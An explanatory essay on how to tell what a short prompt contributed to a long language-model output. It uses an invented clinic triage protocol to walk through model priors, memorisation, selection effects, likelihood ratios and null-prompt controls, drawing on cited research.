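# How to tell what a short prompt contributed to a long model output

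## Where the content of a long answer to a short prompt comes from

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A one-line prompt can bring back several pages of detailed, fitting prose. Some of that detail depends on the prompt's wording. The rest would have appeared for almost any request of the same kind, because the model's training makes it likely. The output doesn't show which details depended on the wording, so a reader who is pleased with the result can easily give the prompt too much credit.

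In an invented example, the manager of a small clinic types 16 words into a chat model: "Write a telephone triage protocol for a rural clinic where one nurse works alone at night." (Triage means sorting patients by urgency.) The model returns 900 words. The clinic already has its own 12-clause protocol, which is in neither the prompt nor the model's training data. Eight clauses are standard, such as taking the caller's name and number, asking first about breathing, chest pain and heavy bleeding, passing life-threatening cases to the ambulance service, and keeping a record of the call. The other four are specific to this clinic. The nurse keeps the door locked until a second adult arrives. Patients don't drive in after dark; a volunteer driver fetches them. Calls from the nearby quarry go to the quarry's own medic. The nurse calls back every caller over 70 at six in the morning, whatever their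 complaint. The manager compares the two documents, finds them strikingly alike, and concludes that the prompt conveyed the protocol.

### From prompt to text

Before the model can do anything with the 16 words, software cuts them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. According to the model card for OpenAI's *gpt oss*, a family of models that anyone can download, their list has 201,088 entries. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every entry on the list as the next token. A sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the end, and the model computes a fresh set of probabilities from the longer sequence. The loop runs until an end marker comes up. The probability of a whole output y₁, y₂, …, yₙ after a prompt x is therefore a product of conditional probabilities:

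p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Products like this shrink fast as the text gets longer. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that if each token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 90%, the whole passage has a probability of about 0.5%. A 900-word output has perhaps 1,200 tokens, so at 90% per token the chance of getting exactly that text is about 1 in 10⁵⁵. It is therefore more useful to ask why the output has certain features, such as the question about chest pain, than why the model wrote this exact text. That question may appear in nearly every run even though no two runs match word for word.

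How much runs differ depends partly on the sampling procedure. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Most chat services instead draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, which a setting called temperature flattens or sharpens. So chance is also a source of content. A draft may mention a volunteer driver only because of a random draw, and because every token becomes part of the input for the next, that mention can lead to a paragraph about drivers.

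The model also receives more than the 16 words. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers, a chat model continues a sequence of tokens, like any other language model, and a template turns the conversation into that sequence. Control tokens mark whether a passage belongs to the system (standing directions on how the model should act), the user or the assistant. For many models, the template ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn; without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. The system message can add much more. In one of the guide's examples, it tells the model to talk like a pirate, the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, and the model replies in pirate talk. A reader who saw only the question could wrongly attribute the pirate talk to the question or the model's training, when it came from the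 system message.

Users often cannot read the system message. OpenAI's format for the gpt-oss models begins with a system message that gives the model an identity, a knowledge cutoff, the current date and a level of reasoning effort. The programmer Simon Willison complained in September 2026 that Anthropic publishes only the core of the system prompt for its Claude models. Claude had listed further blocks in its context, covering memory, past chats, web search and file creation, though a model's description of its own context is weaker evidence than the text would be. The memory block is the main concern for the clinic's manager. If an earlier chat mentioned the quarry, a sentence about the quarry in the new protocol could come from that block, and the manager would wrongly attribute it to the 16-word prompt.

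That leaves the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which hold whatever the model retains from its training text.

### Priors and memorised text

In statistics, a prior is the probability someone gives to a hypothesis before looking at the evidence. A language model's prior is what it tends to produce because of its training, before the content of a particular prompt has any effect. It includes vocabulary, layout, default topics and the kinds of advice the model usually gives. A fixed system prompt is not part of the prior, but its effect looks much the same from outside because it pushes every user's output in the same direction.

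In the extreme case, the content is text the model has memorised. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books and found that most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was the exception for some popular titles. Given the six-token seed "Mr. and Mrs. D", it produced the whole 304-page first Harry Potter novel almost verbatim, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Apart from choosing the decoding settings, the researchers helped only by inserting the next chapter heading whenever the model tried to stop at the end of a chapter. They counted a 50-token passage as memorised if the model would reproduce it with a probability of at least 0.1%. To check this measure for false positives, they applied it to a novel from 2025, too recent to be in the training data. No passage reached even 10⁻¹³%, apart from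 the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

The six-token seed selected the novel, since other opening words would have led to a different output, but the text of the novel came from the model's weights. The triage protocol probably sits further along the same scale. The model's weights could hold what many such protocols have in common even if it had not memorised any one of them, and a prompt that only names the genre would then bring out the eight standard clauses.

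### Stated, implied and default content

Content is *stated* if the prompt spells it out, as when both the prompt and the output mention a lone nurse, a telephone and a night shift. Content is *implied* if the prompt doesn't state it but the model adds it because, in the training text, it tends to appear with something the prompt does state. "Rural" may lead the model to add a line about long waits for an ambulance, and "alone" may lead it to add one about whom to phone for a second opinion. If the prompt said "city-centre" instead of "rural", the line about waiting should disappear. Content is there by *default* if it appears whether or not the prompt calls for it, like numbered headings or a closing reminder to review the document every year.

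Transmitted content consists of the features of the output that depend on the prompt and change when the relevant part of it changes. It includes both stated and implied content, because counting only what the prompt spells out would understate its contribution. Whether a feature is implied or default depends on the comparison prompt. The instruction to ask about chest pain depends on the word "triage", so it is implied content when compared with a prompt for a cake recipe. It is a default when compared with a bare request for a triage protocol, because the details about the clinic, the nurse and the night did not contribute to it. Anyone who claims that a prompt conveyed something therefore has to name the part of the prompt they mean.

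Models often meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested three models on explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions, with 20 plausible requirements for each task. Each prompt contained 10 of the 20, and they measured how often the outputs met the included and omitted requirements. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for format requirements and 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in particular circumstances (a warning about the weather, for example).

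The most relevant finding for the clinic is that models met 65.2% of requirements taken from developers' existing prompts even when the prompt left them out. So an output can meet a requirement in the prompt without that requirement having caused it. However, the test prompts still contained 10 other requirements, which may have hinted at the missing ones, so the 41.1% mixes implied content with defaults. The models tested (GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B) are also old by now. Since o3-mini did better than Llama at this, current models may well supply more without being asked.

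### Prompting as inference about a hidden task

Why should a few words bring so much with them? An influential early answer came from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They started from the observation that documents hang together. A short biography on Wikipedia typically moves from name to nationality to occupation, and a model that has to predict its next word does better if it works out what sort of document it is in. Xie and colleagues treat the sort of document as a hidden variable, the latent concept. For a finite list of concepts, their formula for the output is

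p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over all the concepts. The prompt shifts weight among the concepts, and the favoured concepts fill in the content.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work in the clinic. It assumes that only two concepts matter, triage protocols and safety policies for lone workers. A rule about locking the door appears in 1% of triage protocols and 20% of lone-worker policies. If the prompt puts 99% of the weight on triage protocols and 1% on lone-worker policies, about 1.2% of outputs contain the rule. If adding the word "alone" shifts the weights to 90% and 10%, the figure rises to 2.9%. The rule becomes more than twice as likely even though "alone" doesn't refer to locking doors, but about 97% of outputs still don't include it.

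Xie and colleagues' proof covers prompts made of worked examples ("Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was…"). As examples accumulate, the weight on every wrong concept shrinks towards zero, provided each example adds more information about the right concept than the unnatural joins between examples destroy. They then trained small models on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as predicted. It collapsed when the training text had only one concept or when the prompts came from concepts absent from training. On this account, a prompt can select only from what the model learned in training, so if the prompt doesn't mention the quarry's medic, he must come from training.

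The account is a model of prompting, not an established mechanism. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that the result is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language. A single 16-word instruction is very different from a string of worked examples. Newer evidence from full-sized models does support the account. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) fed six open models long strings of letters from 40 artificial random processes. They could read something close to the ideal Bayesian estimate of each process's hidden state from the models' internal activations. They had designed 30 of the processes themselves, so large models can evidently pick up patterns that were unlikely to be in their training data. But predictions took 5,000 to 10,000 tokens to settle, and a short prompt provides far less evidence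 than that.

Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Relationship between Prompts and Response Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, extend the idea to ordinary requests. A vague prompt fits several concepts, so answers vary from run to run, and each relevant detail reduces the number of concepts that fit. Their proof assumes a model that maps prompts to concepts perfectly. A strong default can also produce consistent answers, so consistency alone doesn't show that a prompt was informative. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, prove that some tasks become indistinguishable when telling them apart takes more information than the prompt can carry.

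### Leaning on word frequency

The simplest prior a model could have is a table of how common each token is. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that models do contain something close to such a table, and measured how heavily they lean on it. The last step of a language model multiplies an internal state by a large matrix to get a score for every token. In every model family they examined, a single direction in the space of internal states reproduces the token frequencies of a large training corpus. Splitting the final state into a part along that direction and a remainder gives

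p(token | context) ∝ p(token's overall frequency)^λ × (support from the context)

The exponent λ is the prior loading factor. If one word is 10,000 times as common as another, it starts with an advantage of 10,000 to 1 at λ = 1, 100 to 1 at λ = 0.5, and none at λ = 0.

Liu and colleagues tracked λ through 200 passages from Wikipedia articles. It started high, dropped quickly, and levelled off at a value that was generally lower for larger models. To test whether length alone could produce that curve, they shuffled the tokens in the same passages, which kept the words and the length but removed the meaning. λ then stayed high throughout. When they spliced two articles together, λ jumped at the join and fell again as the second article continued. λ was also higher after a vague opening, "In this world, we can find the", than after a more specific one, "In the Louvre, we can find the".

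This is good evidence that context displaces the crudest prior, but it settles little about the clinic, because word frequencies don't affect whether a triage protocol includes a question about chest pain. Richer priors do, but Liu and colleagues only speculate about those. The context that lowers λ also includes the model's own earlier output. By the 300th word of the protocol, the model is conditioning on the manager's 16 words and about 300 of its own, so a low λ at that point shows that the text is coherent but not that the prompt supplied the content.

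### Why the answer matters

If the standard clauses come from the model's defaults, the manager doesn't control them. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models and found that 5.9% of the requirements left out of a prompt lost more than 20% in accuracy after an update, almost twice the share for requirements the prompt stated. One minor update of GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce skimmable text, with no change to the prompts. If a clinic files the 16-word prompt as its specification, a model update could remove a clause in the same way.

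Defaults also produce the wrong result when someone wants something unusual, sometimes even when the prompt is explicit. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 8B a coded word and the rule for decoding it. The model correctly worked out the letters i, n, f, i, d, e, l one at a time, but then answered "infield", a more likely continuation than "infidel". Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024, and stronger models should make fewer of these mistakes. But that prompt completely determined the answer, whereas the manager's prompt contains nothing about the volunteer driver or the six o'clock calls.

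Writing all 12 clauses into the prompt is probably the right remedy here, but this approach works less well as the list grows. Yang and colleagues found that models met 98.7% of requirements given one at a time, while GPT-4o met 85.0% when a prompt contained 19 of them. They advise leaving out requirements the model meets without being told, and continuing to test for them after every update. A prompt writer can only do this after finding out which requirements those are.

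## Stating the claim and judging what a convincing output proves

The clinic manager claims that the prompt conveyed the protocol, but almost no output could refute that claim as stated. If a draft leaves out the locked door, the manager can say the model grasped the general idea. If it mentions "local emergency contacts", the manager can count that as a reference to the quarry's medic. To make the claim testable, the manager has to write down which results would prove it wrong before seeing any output.

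### A claim that can fail

People who use language models for research have the same problem, and some of them now commit themselves in advance. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers put their predictions, pass and fail criteria, exact prompts and judging scripts into one locked file before they generated any data. Their reason was that criteria in ordinary language are easy to reword later. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, give a template for such a file. It has fields for the hypothesis, the quantity to compute from the outputs, the prompt and sampling settings, the treatment of invalid outputs, and the sample size. The manager's version could look like this:

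| Part of the claim | What the manager writes before generating anything |
|---|---|
| Target | The clinic's 12-clause protocol, in its current version |
| Wording under test | "for a rural clinic where one nurse works alone at night" |
| Features to score | One yes-or-no question per clause, such as "Does the output tell the nurse to call back every caller over 70 at six in the morning?" |
| Counter-default clauses | The locked door, the volunteer driver, the quarry's medic, the six o'clock calls |
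| Samples | 20 outputs from one named model version, each in a new chat with memory switched off |
| Selection | Score all 20; rerun an output once if it breaks off before the end |
| Result that refutes the claim | Fewer than 10 of the 20 outputs contain at least three of the four counter-default clauses |

The eight standard clauses stay on the list, but the model would probably include them anyway, so their presence is little evidence of what the prompt contributed. The test depends on the four counter-default clauses, which are requirements the model rarely meets unless the prompt conveys them. Marking a clause as counter-default is a prediction, so if locked doors appear in outputs from the bare request "Write a telephone triage protocol" more often than the manager expected, that clause loses its mark. The manager should also decide before reading any drafts whether a similar instruction,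 such as "Check on elderly callers the next day", counts as the six o'clock rule.

The manager's claim will almost certainly fail this test, since the 16 words mention no driver, quarry or morning call. A narrower claim might pass, such as that "rural" brings in a line about ambulance delays. Detecting weak effects takes far more samples. In the previous section's invented example, the word "alone" raised the rate of the locked-door rule from 1.2% to 2.9%. In 20 outputs from either prompt, the rule would most likely appear once or not at all.

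A written plan also protects less here than in a medical trial, where researchers commit to the plan before the data exist. The manager could try 50 wordings on a language model before writing the plan, find one that works, and then "predict" its success. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose freezing the whole procedure and running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tried this on two questions with known answers: how many peer reviews from 2020 an AI had written (they assumed none), and how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days (half the time). They applied 11 combinations of prompt and settings to 20 models. When a combination gave a false result on one model, it failed to carry over to the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the food diaries.

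Some of that protection is probably just noise disappearing. A food-diary result counted as false once it reached 53% on a sample of 100 pairs of days, a figure that chance can easily produce. Moving to the next model also changes the manager's question, because a prompt might really convey a clause to one model and not to its successor.

### What a convincing output is worth

Suppose the manager made no plan and simply found the first output convincing. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, measure the value of such an impression with a likelihood ratio. Let T mean that the prompt transmitted the content, and C that the output looks convincing. Then

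Λ = Pr(C | T) / Pr(C | not T)

By Bayes' rule, the odds on T after seeing a convincing output are the odds beforehand multiplied by Λ.

Invented numbers for the clinic illustrate this. Suppose 95% of outputs would convince the manager if the prompt had transmitted the protocol, and 90% would if it had not, because the eight standard clauses turn up either way. Λ is then 1.06, so a convincing output raises the probability of transmission from 50% to only 51%. Now suppose the manager accepts only outputs that contain at least three of the four counter-default clauses, and that 80% would pass with transmission and 1% without it. Λ is then 80, and a pass raises the probability from 50% to almost 99%. The stricter test misses more genuine cases, but passing it is much stronger evidence of transmission.

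The denominator matters most because the numerator can increase only slightly. Raising Pr(C | T) from 0.95 to its maximum of 1 increases Λ by about 5%, while cutting Pr(C | not T) from 0.9 to 0.01 multiplies Λ by 90. Generative models raise the denominator because their training favours text that people find plausible, whether or not it fits the case. Kamitani and Shirakawa cite a 2023 study in which reviewers mistook 32% of abstracts written by ChatGPT for genuine ones. Current models write much better, so the share could well be higher today.

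### How 19.8 bits shrink to 1.4

The match can feel impressive even if 90% of outputs produced without any transmission would also have convinced the manager. Kamitani and Shirakawa attribute this to the reader picturing a vast number of possible outputs, N, and treating the one that fits as a hit with a chance of 1 in N. The model's outputs actually concentrate on a small part of that range. If γ is the probability that a single output looks convincing without any transmission, the effective number of options is k = 1/γ, and the reader overestimates the evidence by a factor of N/k. Kamitani and Shirakawa call this overestimate phantom evidence and measure it on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of N/k adds one bit.

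Selection and leakage enlarge it further. Selection means making several attempts and reporting the best. Leakage means that information about the right answer reaches the output or the scoring by some other route. Their approximation for the full denominator is

Pr(C | not T) ≈ 1 − (1 − g)^m, with g = (1 − λ)γ + λr

where m is the effective number of independent attempts, λ is the degree of leakage, and r is the probability that a leaked attempt looks convincing without transmission.

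Their running example, with numbers chosen for illustration, has N = 1,000,000, k = 50, m = 20, no leakage, and a 0.9 probability that a genuine result looks convincing (its power). The evidence then shrinks in two steps:

| What the reader allows for | Chance of a convincing output without transmission | Λ | Evidence in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million equally likely options | 0.000001 | 900,000 | 19.8 |
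| Only 50 effective options | 0.02 | 45 | 5.5 |
| 50 effective options and the best of 20 analyses | 0.33 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

Confusing the imagined range with the effective one accounts for 14.3 bits, and selection for another 4.1. A reader who began at 50% should end at 73% rather than near certainty. With 35 analyses instead of 20, a convincing result would be more likely than not even if nothing had been transmitted. A small leak would cancel the remaining evidence. If λ is 0.1 and leaked attempts look convincing 90% of the time, the denominator rises to about 0.90, the same as the numerator.

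All three errors can occur at the clinic. If nine in ten generic triage protocols would have seemed just as fitting, the effective number of options is only 1.1, not the million documents the manager imagines. Selection occurs if the manager keeps rewording the prompt until they like a draft. Leakage could come through the chat model's memory.

### Keeping the best output

Selection is easy to overlook because it also improves the product. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) tests the common practice of generating N answers and keeping the one that a scoring model rates highest. On 1,000 prompts from a film-review dataset, average quality rose with N, but so did the number of unacceptable answers that the scorer rated as good, from 104 with one attempt to 210 with 32. A manager who only wants a usable protocol should generate several and keep the best, but one who wants to know what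 the prompt contributed needs to see all of them.

The advantage from selection also differs between models, so no standard correction can account for it. *LabInstruct* (2026), a benchmark for videos of laboratory procedures, generated three videos per task on 40 tasks and kept the best. This raised MiniMax H3's score by 2.5 points, Wan 3.0's by 11.1 and Seedance 2.0's by 14.0. Of the three models, H3 ranked first with one attempt but last with the best of three. Selection helps more when a model's outputs vary more, and the same should hold for prompts. A vague prompt may produce more varied drafts than a precise one, and so gain more from a manager who keeps the best.

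If the manager picks the draft closest to the clinic's own protocol, the choice adds information about the clinic that comes from the manager's knowledge, not the prompt. Picking one draft out of 20 can add up to log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits.

### Why polish adds no evidence

A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, puts a limit on what any later step can add. It uses mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Kamitani and Shirakawa apply it to research data. For the clinic, the chain runs from the requirements to the prompt, from the prompt to the output, and from the output to the manager's verdict. If each step depends only on the one before it, then

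I(requirements; prompt) ≥ I(requirements; output) ≥ I(requirements; verdict)

Suppose the managers of 1,000 rural clinics all type the same 16 words. Each clinic has one nurse at night and its own house rules, but nothing in the prompt distinguishes one clinic from another, so all their outputs come from the same distribution. One clinic may get a draft that mentions a volunteer driver, but every other clinic was just as likely to get that draft. Longer drafts, better formatting and more confident wording don't change those odds.

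Asking another model to grade the draft doesn't help either if the grader is given only the draft. A grader that also has the clinic's protocol can do better, because it has information from outside the chain. Corrections typed into the chat, a memory of earlier conversations, and a choice made by someone who knows the answer also come from outside the chain. Each can make the output fit the clinic better, but that improvement doesn't come from the original prompt.

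Better processing can still preserve information that worse processing would lose. A weak model might ignore the word "alone", while a stronger one might use it well. The inequality only means that neither model can get more information about this particular clinic from the prompt than the prompt contains.

### Realistic pictures from shuffled brain data

In a well-documented case from brain research, a generator supplied what readers credited to the input. Researchers in this field try to use brain scans to reconstruct the picture a person is looking at. A program called a translator, trained on pairs of scans and pictures, converts brain activity into numerical features, and an image generator turns the features into a picture. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) examined two such methods, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser.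 Both use features derived from text captions, and their generators normally make images from written descriptions. Both had produced realistic pictures on the Natural Scene Dataset, which has up to 30,000 brain samples from each of eight people.

Shirakawa and colleagues reran the methods on scans of one person from that dataset and one person from Deeprecon, a dataset whose test pictures come from categories missing from its training pictures. On Deeprecon, the results still looked realistic but were much less like what the person had seen. Even when the person had looked at simple geometric shapes, the methods produced realistic images that looked little like them. An older method called iCNN, which doesn't use text features, gave faithful results on both datasets.

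Shirakawa and colleagues then destroyed the signal by shuffling the recorded values for each small volume of the brain across the test pictures, so that the scans no longer had anything to do with what the person saw. They generated five images per test picture and kept the one most similar to the target, as the developers of StableDiffusionReconstruction had done to choose their published examples. Some of the results were still convincing. This tests the denominator directly, with selection included, but they showed only examples and didn't report how often the results were convincing.

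The dataset helps explain the result. Its pictures fell into only about 40 clusters, such as airplanes, giraffes and tennis, and the test pictures came largely from the same clusters as the training pictures. A linear translator can only output weighted mixtures of its training features, so when those features are clustered, its predictions stay close to the clusters. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. With so few kinds of output, five attempts will often include a picture that resembles the true one. When the researchers left a whole cluster out of the training data, the translator often failed to identify any picture from that cluster. When the true picture was compared against all 8,859 training pictures, the predicted caption-style features identified it almost 0% of the time.

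In a last check, Shirakawa and colleagues left out the brain data and gave the generators the true features of the target picture. The two text-guided methods returned a similar kind of scene but not the same picture, so even a perfect reading of the brain would not have produced the right details. The researchers conclude that the images were largely a mixture of sorting into familiar categories and invention by the generator. The clinic's draft may well be a similar mixture.

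The critics are not neutral, since iCNN came from the laboratory of one of them, Yukiyasu Kamitani. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026), a review by a separate group, compiled later tests in which human raters chose between two alternatives. For pictures that people had actually seen, the raters were right 49.6% of the time with StableDiffusionReconstruction, no better than chance, and 80.1% of the time with Brain-Diffuser. So Brain-Diffuser did transmit some information from the brain, although getting the category right may be enough to reach that score.

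Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research*, found similar problems in Koide-Majima and colleagues' study of imagined pictures. The main figures showed only the participant with the best results, and the published code produced worse images for pictures the paper had left out. The scoring was also circular, because it used the same kind of features the method had tried to match. When the critics rebuilt images from one set of those features, the images scored about 75% on a two-way test in that feature space but close to the 50% chance level on a pixel comparison. The clinic's manager would make the same mistake by asking a model for a professional-sounding protocol and then scoring how professional it sounds.

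To deal with selection, Zhang, Liang and Zhou propose fixing the number of samples and the selection rule beforehand and drawing the examples at random. This would suit the clinic too. Of the six image-producing studies they checked against this proposal, three reported what it requires, two did so partly and one did not.

### How far the framework goes

Kamitani and Shirakawa accept that the 19.8 bits in their example depend entirely on N, a guess about what a reader imagines, and they advise reporting phantom evidence only against a stated baseline. The 1.4 bits don't depend on N, so the manager can ignore it and estimate the two probabilities in Λ.

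The effective number of options is harder to avoid. Kamitani and Shirakawa define it as 1/γ. They acknowledge that other ways of counting give larger numbers and that theirs suits their argument best. The choice matters because with 500 effective options instead of 50, the same example would leave 4.5 bits, enough to raise a reader's confidence from 50% to about 96%.

The selection formula also treats the attempts as independent, but 20 rewordings of one prompt are not. Kamitani and Shirakawa say that nobody can count the effective number of attempts exactly, so they ask researchers to record what they tried. Correlation also weakens the evidence from repeated successes. If every pair of n results has a correlation of ρ, the results are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, 100 successes are worth about nine independent ones, and no number of successes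 is worth more than ten.

One objection is that the framework isn't new. Kamitani and Shirakawa agree that the mathematics is ordinary Bayesian inference, but say their contribution is to identify the denominator as the term that generative AI inflates. Another objection is that, as models improve, convincing outputs will increasingly be correct. They reply that this holds only where training or checking links convincingness to correctness, as when a computer verifies a proof. That seems right for the clinic. A better model will write a safer triage protocol, which may be all the manager needs, but the 16-word prompt still doesn't mention that the quarry has a medic. The model's better defaults may even make a protocol more convincing when its content didn't come from the prompt.

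The objection that matters most in practice is that competent evaluators always measure the chance rate rather than assuming it is 1 in N. Kamitani and Shirakawa accept this too, but warn that the measurement has to include the whole procedure. If the manager chose the best of 20 drafts from the real prompt, the comparison must also use the best of 20 drafts from the bare request, chosen by the same rule and scored with the same questions.

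## Running the model without the content: null-prompt controls

A null prompt is an input that lacks the content under test, such as the bare request "Write a telephone triage protocol." If the evaluator runs the model equally often on the null and real prompts and scores both sets of outputs the same way, the difference between the scores estimates what the content contributed. Choosing the null is harder than calculating this difference, because even an empty input affects what the model writes.

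### Scoring the clinic's prompt

The clinic manager's 16-word prompt would almost certainly fail this test, so suppose the manager adds a second sentence: "The nurse must stay safe, patients shouldn't drive after dark, and older callers need checking on." We now test the claim that the details in this 32-word prompt convey the clinic's protocol. The frame-only null prompt keeps the request for a triage protocol and drops everything about the clinic.

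The manager runs each prompt 50 times on the same model version, with the same system message, temperature and length limit, and starts a new chat with memory off each time. Alternating between the two prompts guards against a model update halfway through. The manager then shuffles the 100 outputs, hides which prompt each came from, and asks the same 12 yes-or-no questions about every one. A scoring rule fixed beforehand counts any routine next-morning call to older patients as the six o'clock rule. With invented scores, the averages per output are:

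| Clauses | Full prompt | Frame-only prompt | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 1.5 (1.1 to 1.9) |
| 8 standard | 7.4 | 7.3 | 0.1 (−0.2 to 0.4) |
| 4 counter-default | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 (1.1 to 1.7) |

The intervals come from the standard error of a difference between two averages:

SE = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

Here s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of the clause count under the real prompt and the null, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of outputs. For the counter-default clauses, standard deviations of 0.9 and 0.4 give a standard error of 0.14, so the 95% interval is about 1.4 ± 0.28.

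The frame-only prompt reaches 83% of the full prompt's score without a word about the clinic. Nearly all of the remaining 1.5 clauses are counter-default ones, and the counts for single clauses show which:

| Counter-default clause | Full prompt | Frame-only prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Locked door | 31 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Volunteer driver | 22 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Quarry's medic | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
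| Morning calls | 27 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

The second sentence hints at three of these clauses but not the quarry. The medic appears in none of the 50 outputs, but his true rate could still be above zero, because a clause with a true rate of 6% would be absent from a sample of 50 about one time in 20. The lenient rule for morning calls raises their default rate to 16%, which is fine as long as the manager applies the same rule to both sets of outputs.

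If the full prompt produces longer drafts, part of the difference is due to length, because longer drafts have room for more clauses. Asking for 900 words in both prompts would remove most of this effect. The intervals cover only the chance variation between outputs, not the variation from the choice of null prompt. "Draft a phone triage procedure" might score 7.2 or 7.8 instead of 7.5, and running three or four such wordings would show how much the wording matters.

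### What each null measures

| Null | What the model receives | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Empty string | No text at all | What does this model write when nothing steers it? |
| Punctuation or a neutral opening | "." or "Actually," | Which topics and styles does it drift towards? |
| Bare chat template | The usual markers around an empty user turn | How does the assistant handle a user who hasn't asked for anything? |
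| Frame-only prompt | "Write a telephone triage protocol" | What would any request for this kind of document have produced? |
| Random noise | Random values in the same format as the real input | Does the system do better with a real input than with a meaningless one? |

An empty string suits a base model, which has been trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used an empty string for base models and a neutral instruction such as "Generate a text" for chat models. They tested two families of small models whose training data is public. Text generated this way was closer to the training data than the models' continuations of 1,000-token human-written passages, which supports treating it as a sample of the prior.

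Very little of that text would be a triage protocol, though, so nearly every clause would score zero and the manager would attribute 9.0 clauses to the prompt instead of 1.5. The 9.0 figure is correct for the prompt as a whole, but it is wrong for the clinic's details, whose contribution has to be measured against the frame-only prompt.

### "N/A" is an input too

Researchers used null inputs to correct classifiers before using such inputs to judge long outputs. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) dealt with models that label a text after seeing a few labelled examples in the prompt. The choice and order of the examples can bias the model towards one label regardless of the text. To measure this bias, the method keeps the examples but replaces the text with the string "N/A", a mask placeholder or the empty string, and averages the label probabilities across the three. It then divides the probabilities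 for the actual text by these averages and rescales the results to total 100%. Suppose a model gives "positive" 70% on the null inputs and 75% on a film review, with the rest on "negative". The corrected probability of "positive" for the review is only 56%.

Inputs meant to be content-free can still bias the model. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) found that correcting GPT-J, an early open model, with "N/A" left it slightly biased towards the positive label, and that a longer string of "N/A" made this worse. The same number of random English words didn't have this effect. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a similar failure in tasks where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. Filling both slots with "N/A" makes them identical, which biases the model towards yes. The 2021 method is still used for comparison, for example in *RBCorr* (2026). Similarly,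 a manager who asked for "a telephone triage protocol for N/A" might get blank fields that neither the real prompt nor the bare request would produce.

### Neutral openings and the chat template

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, tested near-empty prompts on a large scale. They wrote 36 short openings that name no topic, six in each of six styles, including conversational phrases ("Actually,"), expository ones ("This article presents,") and bare punctuation. They drew 16,000 samples from each of 16 open models, 256,000 in all, without a chat template, and used another run of one of the models to label the topics. The four model families had clearly different preferences:

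| Family | Programming and mathematics | Religion | Share of programming text at advanced or expert level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 51.7% | under 0.05% | 68.2% |
| Qwen | 22.7% | 2.6% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek | 19.9% | 4.6% | 56.4% |
| Llama | under 19.9% | 1.9% | 27.6% |

Llama wrote the most literature (9.1% of its output), and Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions. A simple classifier could identify the model family from a single output 80.4% of the time, so a null sample from one model can't replace one from another.

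Kwon and Zou found that topic shares barely changed between two halves of the openings in each style, but did change between styles. Expository openings produced more medicine and biology, while conversational openings and punctuation produced more mathematics and programming. "This article presents," would therefore give a more medical baseline than a full stop, even though neither mentions medicine. The shares are also a poor guide to what a model does once it has a task. GPT-OSS wrote about law in less than 0.2% of its samples, yet Kwon and Zou note that it isn't necessarily worse than the other models on legal tests.

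All 16 models had already been trained as assistants or reasoning models, and leaving out the template doesn't undo that training. Together AI's website summary of the study, *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think* (2026), therefore goes too far when it describes these outputs as a glimpse of the model's prior "before alignment and prompting take over". More than a quarter of the repetitive outputs from Qwen and GPT-OSS contained stock assistant phrases such as "let me know".

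With the template in place, models often respond to a user message like "Let's think step by step." with a short question instead, such as "What would you like to think through step by step?" Kwon and Zou attribute this to training chat models to work out what a user wants. An empty turn gives the model even less information, so it will probably produce a greeting or a similar question. Such a reply shows how the assistant handles an unclear message, but not what protocol it writes by default. It meets none of the clinic's 12 clauses, so using it as the baseline would credit the prompt with all nine.

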